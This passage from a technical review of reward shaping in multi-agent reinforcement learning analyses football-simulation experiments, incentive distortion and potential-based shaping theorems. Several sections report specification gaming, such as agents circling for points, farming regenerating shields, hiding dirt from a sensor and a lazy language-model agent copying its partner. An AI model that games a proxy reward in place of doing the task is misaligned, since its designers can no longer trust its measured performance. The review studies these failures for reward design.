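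They trained two versions of the team with VDN. One received only the goal difference and the other also received the danger estimate. Each trained for 2 million steps, with five random seeds, against attackers at the hardest setting. The shaped teams learned faster from the beginning. At the end, the researchers tested the policies over 32 new episodes at each difficulty:

| Attackers | Average goal difference with shaping | Without shaping |
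|---|---|---|
| Hard | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Medium | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Easy | −0.07 | −0.12 |

If the defenders never scored, the hard attackers scored in 15% of episodes against the shaped teams and in 40% against the unshaped teams. The researchers also describe one episode from each version. Without shaping, all four defenders rushed towards the ball and left space behind them for an attacker to run into. With shaping, one centre-back challenged for the ball, the other stayed back, and a full-back eventually intercepted a pass. These episodes illustrate how the behaviour could differ, but one from each version is too few to show how often it did.

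The published averages have no measure of spread. An average of −0.23 cannot come from 32 episodes, so the figures probably combine 32 episodes from each of the five runs, or 160 in total. In that case, the gap against easy attackers is about 1.5 standard errors and could well be due to chance, while the gap against hard attackers is about five standard errors. This calculation ignores differences between training runs, which cannot be seen in the averages.

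The comparison does not show whether the gain came from the football knowledge in the maps or just from having feedback at every step. Gu and colleagues did not test a simpler dense reward, such as the ball's distance from the goal, or a potential-based version of their own reward. They also do not state the weight of the danger estimate, which another team would need to repeat the experiment.

The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only defending, with fewer players than a full match. The shaped version also needed more computing time because the program had to calculate the danger at every step. They do not say how much more, so the advantage per hour of computing may be smaller than the advantage per step.

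### The checkpoint reward

The checkpoint reward, which pays 0.1 for the first possession in each of ten regions, uses much less football knowledge. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, set the regions by distance from the opponents' goal and added a rule for early goals. A team that scores before visiting all ten regions receives the unpaid remainder along with the reward for the goal. The total for an episode, before discounting, is therefore

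$$\text{goals scored}-\text{goals conceded}+C$$

where $C=1$ if the team has scored at least once, and otherwise $C$ is 0.1 times the number of regions it has visited. A first goal always brings the total to +2 if the team has conceded nothing. A team that takes the ball through all ten regions without scoring gets +1, and a second goal adds only +1.

Awarding the remainder means that a team does not receive less reward for scoring from long range. Without this rule, a goal after visiting four regions would bring a total of 1.4, and a goal after visiting all ten would bring 2.0. Rewarding each region only once prevents a worse problem, in which a team could collect reward by moving the ball back and forth between two regions. If every entry counted, one crossing every 20 steps would bring $150\times0.1=15$ over a 3,000-step match, as much as fifteen goals.

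The limit also means that a team that reaches all ten regions early receives only the ordinary scoring reward for the rest of the match. The checkpoint reward gives a player no direct feedback for a useful run unless the ball then reaches a new region.

Kurach and colleagues tested the checkpoint reward in full 11-a-side matches in which the learner controlled one player at a time and the simulator moved the others. They compared three algorithms. PPO and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. Ape-X DQN learns the value of each action and reuses stored experience. Each entry in the table gives the average goal difference over five runs, first with the scoring reward alone and then with checkpoints added.

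| Algorithm and training steps | Easy opponent | Medium opponent | Hard opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 → 8.71 | −0.84 → 1.11 | −1.39 → −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 → −1.00 | −0.89 → −1.86 | −1.38 → −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 → 12.83 | −0.36 → 5.54 | −0.47 → 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | 8.16 → 7.06 | 2.01 → 2.18 | 0.27 → 1.20 |

The checkpoints made a large difference to PPO and, after long training, to IMPALA. Ape-X DQN had similar results with both rewards, except against the hard opponent, where the gain was about three standard errors.

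The researchers do not explain why Ape-X DQN benefited less. Its longer horizon may be one reason. They tuned the settings separately for each algorithm and reward, and the best discount factor was 0.999 for Ape-X DQN and 0.993 for IMPALA. At 0.999, a goal 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, compared with 3% at 0.993. Reusing stored experience may also have helped, because Ape-X DQN can learn from the same rare goal many times. Nobody tested either explanation. PPO's best discount factor fell from 0.997 without checkpoints to 0.993 with them, as one would expect if a dense reward makes a long horizon less necessary.

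IMPALA's results after 20 million steps show that a dense reward does not always help early in training. However, the researchers chose IMPALA's settings for their results after 500 million steps. The poor start may be due to the bonus for random behaviour, which was about 170 times as large in the settings for the checkpoint reward.

### Several learners on one team

Song and colleagues tested the checkpoint reward in a benchmark where learners controlled every outfield player on a team. The benchmark used six short attacking scenarios, ranging from two attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper to corners and counter-attacks with full teams. An episode ended when the attackers scored or lost the ball, or after 400 steps.

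In all six, teams trained with checkpoints won more often and more consistently than teams trained on goals alone, when results were averaged over five policy-gradient algorithms. For individual algorithms, the dense reward was better in most cases but not all. The researchers think the checkpoints reduced aimless exploration by guiding players towards the goal.

Kurach and colleagues had found only minor differences between the two rewards in short scenarios, many of which were also used in the other study. The number of learners may explain the contrast, since several players exploring at once are less likely to combine well by chance. But the two studies also used different algorithms and different information about the match, so comparing them can't establish whether the number of learners was the cause.

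A dense reward was not enough for every algorithm. QMIX and a related method, QPLEX, won none of their full matches even with checkpoint rewards. Song and colleagues left both out of the averages because they did poorly in the harder scenarios.

### How long the advantage lasts

Some recent systems still need dense rewards to learn useful behavior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player fighting game in which standard algorithms could not learn to play well from wins and losses alone. The designers added a reward for damage inflicted and a penalty for damage received, choosing them so that a higher win rate would also mean a higher expected reward. That may not hold for every choice of weights on the two kinds of damage, because the weights also control how aggressively the agent plays.

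*ARMS* (2026) learns the dense reward from recorded episodes. It ranks the episodes by their sparse reward and trains a network to give each agent per-step rewards that fit the ranking. This improved learning in tasks with rare or delayed rewards. But the ranking requires episodes with different outcomes, so the method could not learn a reward from the episodes of a team that has never scored or conceded.

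Learning to play football takes a lot of computation even with dense rewards. TiZero needed about 40 days of training on hundreds of processors, according to Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*. They improved TiZero's sample efficiency by 18.8% by adding a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

Other results suggest that agents trained with a sparse reward can catch up if training lasts long enough. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a sparse reward than with a dense one, but performed equally well by the end of training.

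*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) compared training with and without a dense reward over time in a two-player strategy game. Each player gathers an army, takes territory and tries to capture the opponent's general. Four training runs used only the result of the game as the reward, +1 or −1. Another four added the change in a measure of the player's lead in army and land. This measure reached its maximum of 0.6 when the player had at least 60% more army and 30% more land than the opponent.

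The researchers compared the runs by Elo, a rating calculated from the results of games between them. For the first 1,500 training iterations, the shaped runs were slightly behind on average. By 5,000 iterations, after about a day of training, they led by 149 points and won 75% of direct games. At 10,000 iterations, the lead had shrunk to 93 points. Two of the four pairs of runs were level, and in the other two the shaped run led by 152 and 219 points.

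All eight runs also provided early feedback by starting the two generals only two to six cells apart, much like starting the walker close to its goal. The distance grew as the learner improved. The short starting distance may explain the slow start of the shaped runs, since a player who can often win by chance has less need of a reward for gathering an army.

Straka and colleagues trained their final agent the same way, without shaping, on roughly ten times as much experience. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The team expects shaping's advantage to narrow further with more training, but did not train a shaped agent at that scale.

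## When collecting the proxy pays better than winning

A dense reward helps a team when the behaviour that earns it leads to goals or wins. If another behaviour earns more reward, a team that learns well will find that behaviour, and more training will only make the team better at it.

### What counts as distortion

Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect from the task's own reward, and $J_F(\pi)$ for what it can expect from the proxy reward. Training on $R+wF$ favours the policy with the highest $J_R(\pi)+wJ_F(\pi)$. Call that policy $\pi'$, and call the policy with the best true outcome $\pi^*$. The added reward distorts incentives if

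$$J_R(\pi')<J_R(\pi^*)$$

Even a learner that made no mistakes would choose $\pi'$, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help.

For a team that shares one reward and plays a fixed opponent, $\pi$ is the joint policy of all its players. If the opponents learn too, or teammates have different rewards, the comparison is between Nash equilibria. Lu and colleagues proved that for any shaping reward that is not potential-based, there may be a game in which it changes the Nash equilibria.

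The definition also limits the damage. Since $\pi'$ has the highest shaped return, $J_R(\pi')+wJ_F(\pi')$ is at least $J_R(\pi^*)+wJ_F(\pi^*)$, and rearranging gives

$$J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\pi')\;\le\;w\,\big(J_F(\pi')-J_F(\pi^*)\big)$$

The best policy under the shaped reward can therefore lose no more true return than it gains in added reward. The checkpoint reward adds at most 1 per episode, so it can reduce the true return by at most one goal. Baghi and colleagues add 0.05 for each pass, with no cap on the total. One successful pass every 20 steps would add 7.5 over a 3,000-step match, before discounting. Lin and colleagues, whose design they follow, describe the bonus as a reward for passes made before a goal. If a goal has to follow, a team that keeps passing without scoring earns no bonus.

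According to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This standard is stricter than ruling out incentive distortion because it covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones. A proxy can therefore fail it even when the policy that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the true return.

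An agent can learn to exploit a proxy even when exploiting it scores about the same as doing the task. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small world in which a robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the cells that look clean. Over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that hid the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of none of it, while one that used the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 of the four pieces on average. An agent that Osei trained on the sensor's reward learned to hide dirt and delivered none to the bin. Hiding is quicker because the robot can carry only one load at a time, so discounting favours it.

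An agent that seems to be collecting the proxy may instead have failed to discover that winning gives more reward. Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016), in *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, trained a simulated striker against a goalkeeper, with small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling outside the penalty area. The striker ended up standing on the ball, scoring 1.7 goals per 100 episodes with an average total reward of −0.3. A second striker, trained to push its total reward above a threshold, scored 74.3 goals per 100 episodes and averaged 6.3. Scoring therefore gave more reward even under the shaped reward, but the first striker had not learned to do it. It needed better exploration rather than the change of reward that distortion would call for.

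### Hold or shoot

Suppose a team has the ball where the possession value is 0.1. At each step it can hold the ball, which is safe and changes nothing, or shoot. A shot scores with probability 0.1 and ends the episode whether or not it goes in. The designer adds a *level reward*, which gives the team the current value of the proxy times a weight $w$ at every step, so each step of holding earns $0.1w$.

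With $\gamma=0.99$, holding forever is worth

$$0.1w\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{0.1w}{1-0.99}=10w$$

and shooting is worth 0.1. Once $w$ exceeds 0.01, holding is worth more. At $w=0.02$ it is worth 0.2, twice as much as a shot, and the team that follows the reward perfectly never scores.

Holding for $n$ steps and then shooting is worth $10w(1-\gamma^n)+0.1\gamma^n$. This is a weighted average of the values of never shooting and shooting at once, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. The best policy is to shoot at once when $w$ is 0.009 and never to shoot when $w$ is 0.011. If a designer raises the weight gradually, the best policy switches abruptly from one to the other, with no earlier change to warn them.

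For a possession value $V$ and a scoring chance $p$, holding pays better when

$$w>(1-\gamma)\,\frac{p}{V}$$

If the two are equal, this simplifies to $w>1-\gamma$. The reason is that a possession value of 0.1 already includes the goal that may come later, and the level reward counts that prospect again at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, these rewards add up to 100 times the possession value.

### When holding is risky or time is short

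In a real match, opponents try to take the ball. If the team loses it with probability $q$ after each step of holding, and earns nothing afterwards, the threshold becomes

$$w>\big(1-\gamma(1-q)\big)\frac{p}{V}$$

The table changes one assumption of the original example at a time.

| Change | Holding pays better once $w$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010 |
| 2% risk of losing the ball at each step | 0.030 |
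| 5% risk of losing the ball at each step | 0.060 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 0.050 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Shots score only 2% of the time, but the map still gives 0.1 | 0.002 |

The last row matters early in training because a weight that would be safe for professionals can teach beginners to hold instead of shooting. If they never shoot, they never find out that their shots could improve.

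A final whistle changes the behaviour but not the threshold. With 100 steps left and $w=0.02$, shooting at once is worth 0.100, holding to the end is worth 0.127, and holding for 99 steps then shooting on the last is worth 0.163. The team still takes its one shot with the same chance of scoring, so the delay loses no goals in a single-possession episode. Over a full match it loses many, because a team that shot earlier could have won the ball back and shot again. Without discounting, delay doesn't reduce the value of the shot, so any positive weight makes it worthwhile. This is awkward for designers, since $\gamma=1$ gave the fastest learning in the 11-a-side experiments by Song and colleagues.

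Lowering $\gamma$ can backfire when the goal is far away. Suppose the team can score only by pulling the ball back, spending 100 steps in positions that earn no reward, and then taking the same 10% shot. The delay multiplies the shot's value by $\gamma^{100}$. The threshold is now 0.0037 at $\gamma=0.99$ and only 0.0003 at $\gamma=0.95$, because lowering $\gamma$ reduces the value of the distant goal far more than the value of holding.

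The possession rewards in published football systems are small by this standard. Lin and colleagues introduced a reward of 0.0001 per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, holding the ball safely forever would then be worth 0.01, so shooting would be worse than holding only if the shot had less than a 1% chance of scoring. But at $\gamma=0.999$, holding would be worth 0.1, as much as the shot in the example.

Some designers want the proxy to change the agents' incentives. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) describes football teams trained with different rewards, including one team that received 0.0003 per step for holding the ball so that it would play more cautiously. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025), the preference for holding the ball is one of several weights between 0 and 1 that adjust how the agents play. If the designer wants a cautious style, goal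 difference measures only part of the true outcome, and scoring fewer goals is not necessarily a failure.

### Staying where the reward is

Agents have also collected proxy rewards instead of pursuing the goal in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their designers, reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of making progress.

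The score clearly failed to guide these agents to the amulet. It is harder to tell whether it was distorted in the exact sense, because nobody had an agent that could finish the game and whose score could be compared with theirs. Like the striker on the ball, the campers may have missed a policy that would have earned them more reward.

### Collecting the same bonus repeatedly

An agent receives a level reward for being in a good position and an *event bonus* each time something happens, such as a player touching the ball. It can therefore accumulate bonuses by making the event happen repeatedly. The standard example is a soccer-playing robot that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate rapidly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* explains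 that the robot could keep collecting the reward by alternating between touching and not touching the ball.

A very small bonus can make this worthwhile. A robot that gets a bonus of $b$ per touch and touches the ball every second step collects a discounted total of $b/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $50b$ at $\gamma=0.99$. A bonus of just over 0.002 per touch would be worth more than a shot with a 10% chance of scoring. Penalizing the reverse event removes most of the gain. In *Diversity is Strength*, a team receives a reward of 0.2 for winning possession and −0.2 for losing it, so it gains nothing by giving the ball away and winning it back.

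The same problem can arise when the proxy rewards distance instead of touches. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance and then reach a goal. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a reward for moving towards the goal led the rider to circle without ever arriving. The bicycle approaches the goal for half of each small lap and moves away for the other half, so if approaching is rewarded and moving away is not penalised, every lap adds reward. The walker in the previous section had no such loop, because each step away from the goal lost as much reward as a step towards it gained. Potential-based shaping makes these gains and losses balance exactly.

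The published accounts of these two stories do not compare the reward for cycling with the reward for finishing, but that comparison is available for the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its score includes points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, without ever finishing the race. According to the original report, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the agent scored about 20% higher than human players and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. This is incentive distortion in the strict sense, because circling earned more points than finishing the race.

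Teams can learn to cycle too. In the StarCraft battles of *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a separate agent controls each unit, and the default reward combines damage dealt, enemy units killed and a bonus for winning. Damage to shields counts, and the shields of one of the game's races, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let their shields recover and then shot them down again. Any agent could have ended the cycle by killing the enemy unit, so the agents had to learn together not to. The bonus for winning was not large enough to prevent this. Samvelyan's account gives no win rates, so it doesn't show how many battles the team lost because of the cycle.

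*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a more recent but less clear case, in which one agent in a team of language models becomes lazy, returning nothing or copying its partner. The researchers added a reward for every turn, given by another model that grades reasoning steps. The laziness persisted, which they attribute to reward hacking. That is plausible, since a copied answer may earn a good grade, but a per-turn reward could also fail because its grades are too noisy or too weak to change behaviour.

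### Putting off the win

An agent may also learn a policy that eventually finishes the task but collects other rewards first. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, studied this in µRTS, a simple strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and destroys the enemy. A single policy controls all the player's units. The shaped reward was 5 for winning, 7 for each combat unit produced, and 1 for each resource gathered, each worker produced and each valid attack. Producing one combat unit therefore gave more reward than winning the game.

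In a typical game, the agent trained on this reward built workers, barracks and soldiers and attacked the enemy, but it had still not won at step 6,000. An agent that learned only from the result of the match was about to win at step 440. Early in its training, this second agent often carried out actions chosen by a separate policy that learned from the shaped reward. Over ten training runs, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the shaped agents averaged 0.08 and the best version of the alternative averaged 0.52. The alternative's results varied widely between runs, but its higher average is consistent with the shaped reward giving agents more for collecting it than for winning.

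A shaped reward can delay agents without changing their final score. In another µRTS task, agents had to produce as many combat units as possible. Those with the shaped reward produced 9.57 on average, about the same as the better versions of the alternative, but they gathered all the resources before they started on the army. In Huang and Ontañón's examples, the shaped agent had three combat units at step 1,410, while the other agent had three at step 890. Against an enemy that attacked early, that 520-step delay could decide the game.

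A larger reward for winning would make agents less likely to pursue the proxy instead. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which presents a later version of this environment, sets the reward for winning at 10 and the reward for a combat unit at 4. It acknowledges that an agent may still collect more reward from other behaviour than from winning outright. It avoids a very large reward for winning, citing experience that large numbers can make learning worse.

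### Ending the episode early

Another way to discourage stalling is to penalize the team for every step. *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this in a three-a-side grid version of football, with a penalty of 1 for holding the ball, 2 for moving and 50 for conceding a goal. If such a game ended with the first goal, a team that went more than 50 steps without scoring or conceding would receive a larger total undiscounted penalty than one that conceded immediately.

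Defenders face the same problem when their reward subtracts a measure of danger at every step. Suppose the danger penalty is $c$ per step, and conceding a goal carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode. Defending forever gives a total discounted penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so conceding at once gives a higher return when $c>1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. Most attacks end sooner. If the defenders need 50 steps to clear the ball, their discounted penalty is $39.5c$, and conceding at once gives a higher return when $c$ exceeds 0.025. If their defence also fails 40% of the time after those 50 steps, the threshold falls to 0.019, because they may receive the goal penalty on top of the danger penalties.

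The penalty per step is the weight $w$ times the danger estimate. In the four-cell example, the estimate was 0.26, so surrendering brings a smaller total penalty than defending forever when $w$ exceeds 0.038. Splitting each cell into four raises the estimate to 1.04 and lowers the threshold to 0.0096.

Gu and colleagues do not say that their defenders gave up goals to escape the danger penalty, and the shaped teams conceded less often than the others, whereas giving up goals would have made them concede more often. But in their experiment a foul or a kick out of play also ended the episode, without the penalty for conceding a goal. When goal difference is the only reward, ending the episode this way is as good as any other way of preventing a goal. Adding a danger penalty makes it better than patient defending, because it stops the danger penalties sooner. In a real match, a foul near the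 goal would give the attackers a free kick or a penalty kick, but here the episode would end before they could take it. Counting how the episodes ended would distinguish a team that defends well from one that fouls quickly, which average goal difference cannot do.

Adding a constant to every step's reward makes no difference if all episodes have the same fixed length, but if agents can end an episode, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in a world of three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out or enter the third, which ends the episode. It should keep moving if every step earns +1 and end the episode if every step earns −1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the same dependence on sign for idealised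 agents that plan over all possible environments.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in training. Each agent moved alone through a small grid world and earned rewards for behaving like an expert. When these rewards were always positive, episodes ran to the time limit in every environment and the agents failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where agents could end an episode only by completing the task. In GoToDoor, where an agent could also end an episode without succeeding, always-negative rewards led to shorter episodes but a lower success rate than rewards that could be positive or negative.

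*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found a similar trap in a pendulum-balancing task, where a controller could avoid further penalties by letting the pendulum reach a position that ended the episode. The paper suggests penalizing early endings or adding a bonus for each step survived. A survival bonus larger than the danger charge would remove the defenders' reason to concede, but it would also give them a reason to prolong the episode by leaving the ball with the attackers.

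## Potential-based shaping and what it guarantees in games

Many repairs to a shaped reward, such as a survival bonus, correct one bad incentive but can create another. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a kind of added reward that can avoid this problem. At each step, the agent receives the change in the proxy instead of its current level. Under a few conditions, this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, even if the proxy is inaccurate or its weight is large.

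### The theorem and its proof

Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, such as the possession value of the team's position. This function is the *potential*. Potential-based shaping adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

each time the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor. A weight $w$ makes no difference to the argument, because $w\Phi$ is also a potential.

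The theorem guarantees that, for a single learner, a policy is optimal under $R+F$ exactly when it is optimal under $R$, provided $F$ is potential-based. It also establishes that any other reward for moving between states makes a worse policy optimal in at least one task, so a designer who knows nothing about the task can rely only on the potential-based form.

The first part follows from adding up the shaping rewards along an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does this for an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

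$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent doesn't control its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

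Suppose an attack moves through positions worth 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 and ends with a shot. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $w=1$, the three shaping rewards are 0.0295, 0.0490 and −0.1000, and their discounted sum is −0.02. An attack that started in the same position and lost the ball at once would also receive −0.02. The team gets immediate credit for each good pass, which helps it learn, but the penalty on the last step cancels that credit.

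The same cancellation removes the reward for going in circles. Without discounting, the shaping rewards along a loop that returns to its starting state sum to zero, so the bicycle rider would have gained nothing by circling near the goal.

### Hold or shoot with a potential

In the hold-or-shoot example, a level reward made holding the ball better than shooting once $w$ exceeded 0.01. If the possession value of 0.1 is used as a potential instead, each step of holding earns $w(0.99\times0.1-0.1)=-0.001w$, and holding forever earns a discounted total of $-0.1w$. A shot ends the episode, where the potential is zero, so it earns a shaping reward of $-0.1w$ immediately and is worth $0.1-0.1w$ overall. Shooting is therefore better than holding by 0.1 for any $w$, the same margin as without shaping.

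The result does not depend on an accurate map. If beginners score on only 2% of their shots from a position that the map values at 0.1, shooting is still better by 0.02. Under the level reward, the same error lowered the threshold for endless holding to 0.002.

Defenders benefit in a similar way. If the potential is minus the danger estimate, conceding a goal, clearing the ball and playing on all bring the same total shaping reward from a given starting position, so the defenders no longer have a reason to concede early. They can still end an attack with a foul if the task's own reward has no penalty for fouls, because potential-based shaping does not correct flaws in $R$.

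### A potential of zero at the end

The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ in the sum can change the best policy, because the agent's actions influence where an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two endings. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent receives $100+10\gamma$ on reaching the first and $1{,}000\gamma$ on reaching the second, so it prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

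Grześ addresses the problem by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends, even if only a time limit ended it there. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final step does not solve the problem, because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier.

A programmer could easily overlook the time limit in a football game and read the final potential from the map, as at every other step. With one step left in the hold-or-shoot example, holding would then earn $-0.001w$, while shooting would still earn $0.1-0.1w$. If $w$ is above about 1.01, the team earns more by holding the ball in a good position until the final whistle than by taking its last shot.

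The checkpoint reward in Google Research Football also fails this condition. It grows with the number of regions the team has reached, as a potential could, but the team never has to give the reward back. The distortion is limited because the total checkpoint reward in an episode is capped at the value of one goal.

### The same discount factor

The designer also has to use the learner's discount factor in the shaping reward. If the shaping uses another factor, $\gamma_F$, the added reward splits into two parts:

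$$\gamma_F\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma_F-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed part is harmless, but the last term is a level reward. Using the difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ as the shaping reward for a learner with $\gamma=0.99$ therefore adds 1% of the potential at every step. In the hold-or-shoot example, this makes holding better than shooting once $w$ exceeds 1.

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) had such a mismatch in most of their *SAT-MARL* experiments on a simulated factory, with a discount factor of 1.0 in the shaping and 0.95 in the learning. They judged the practical effect negligible, based on an experiment in which both factors were 1.0. But that experiment also introduced emergency signals that agents had to obey, so it was not a direct comparison. Their agents also trained only on changes in the potential, with no separate task reward to which the theorem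 could apply.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to revise a potential as the team improves, for example by replacing professional possession values with values estimated from the team's own matches. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the program uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it:

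$$F(s,t,s',t')=\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$$

Here $t$ is the time of arrival in $s$ and $t'$ is the time of arrival in $s'$. The terms cancel as before because the program subtracts the same number on departure that it added on arrival. If it recalculated the old state's potential with the new function, the two numbers would no longer match.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never converged. An agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the exit. In one version, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. In another, the upper limit was the agent's distance from the exit, which tended to reward moving away. Over 100 repetitions, agents learned the 41-step route with either kind of shaping and without any, so the guarantee about the best policy held. However, both random potentials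 made them learn more slowly.

### Extending the theorem to several agents

In a game, the designer wants shaping to preserve the Nash equilibria. Two groups independently extended the theorem to games in 2011. As Grześ describes their results, Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria when all agents use the same potential. Lu and colleagues allowed each agent $i$ to have its own potential $\Phi_i$, and also proved that no other form of shaping preserves the equilibria in every game.

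The argument for safety takes four steps:

1. Hold the policies of all the other agents fixed. Agent $i$ now faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the others' behaviour is part of the environment.
2. The shaping rewards cancel along every possible episode. They therefore cancel on average too, and any policy that was worth $V_i(s)$ from state $s$ is now worth $V_i(s)-\Phi_i(s)$.
3. The subtraction is the same for all of agent $i$'s policies, so whichever policy was its best reply to the others still is.
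4. In an equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best reply to the others. Since no agent's best replies have changed, the equilibria are the same with and without shaping.

In the notation of the equilibrium condition, the shaped game requires

$$V_i(s,\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)-\Phi_i(s)\;\ge\;V_i(s,\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)-\Phi_i(s)$$

and the two potentials drop out. The agents do not need to share a potential or even all have one. A coach could give a winger a potential for staying wide and a striker one for getting near the goal without setting them against each other, as a personal scoring bonus would. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tried rewards of this sort in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise. Their potentials encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from teammates and to take on particular roles.

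The argument holds even when players see only part of the state, because the shaping rewards cancel over each episode. During training, however, the program that calculates the potential needs access to everything the potential depends on.

Lu and colleagues prove that other forms are unsafe by constructing a game in which the added reward changes the equilibrium. An added reward that is not potential-based can be larger for one route between two states than for another. For example, it might be 0.2 larger for reaching the penalty area by the wing than through the middle. The constructed game would then have a true reward that is higher for the middle by half that amount, 0.1. A player should go through the middle under the true reward, but under the shaped reward the wing is better by 0.1. The other players in this game have no influence on the outcome, so the added reward alone causes the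 change.

This part of the theorem concerns rewards that must be safe in every game. A designer needs safety in only one game, where an added reward of another form may be harmless. In the hold-or-shoot example, a level reward with a weight of 0.009 leaves the best policy unchanged. But the designer has to know the scoring chances to see that 0.009 is low enough, whereas a potential-based reward is safe without that knowledge.

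The condition on final states also matters in games. Grześ illustrates it with a coordination game in which two agents receive +10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose different actions. The first agent can also take a safe route that avoids this coordination problem. If the −10 state has a large enough potential when the episode ends there, choosing different actions becomes an equilibrium, although it was not one in the original game.

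### Which equilibrium the agents reach

A game can have good and bad equilibria, and under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves both. A midfielder who never passes into space and a winger who never runs there are in equilibrium with or without shaping. Shaping can still affect whether players get stuck in that bad equilibrium, because it changes which actions they try early in training.

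Devlin and Kudenko measured this in the same coordination game, with a reward of +5 for the safe route. They count the safe route as an equilibrium, which is correct as long as the second agent chooses neither action more than 75% of the time, because trying to match it then earns at most 5 on average. Without shaping, the agents rarely learned to coordinate and reached the best outcome less than 10% of the time. This is probably because two agents that still choose at random match only half the time, so trying to coordinate earns 0 on average and the first agent learns to avoid it.

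Each agent then received its own random, constantly changing potentials, with values up to 50. Some versions used uniform random numbers, and others gave the highest potentials to the −10 state. In both cases the agents learned to coordinate more often than without shaping and never settled on the −10 outcome. These potentials contained no useful knowledge about the game, so the improvement must have come from the change in exploration. A potential that favoured the safe route early on could have had the opposite effect.

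Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a learner that keeps a table of action values, shaping with a fixed potential produces the same updates as adding that potential to the initial estimates and training without shaping. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually corrects, and it speeds up or slows down learning depending on how good the guess is. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this equivalence does not hold for potentials that change during training, since no starting table can include later revisions.

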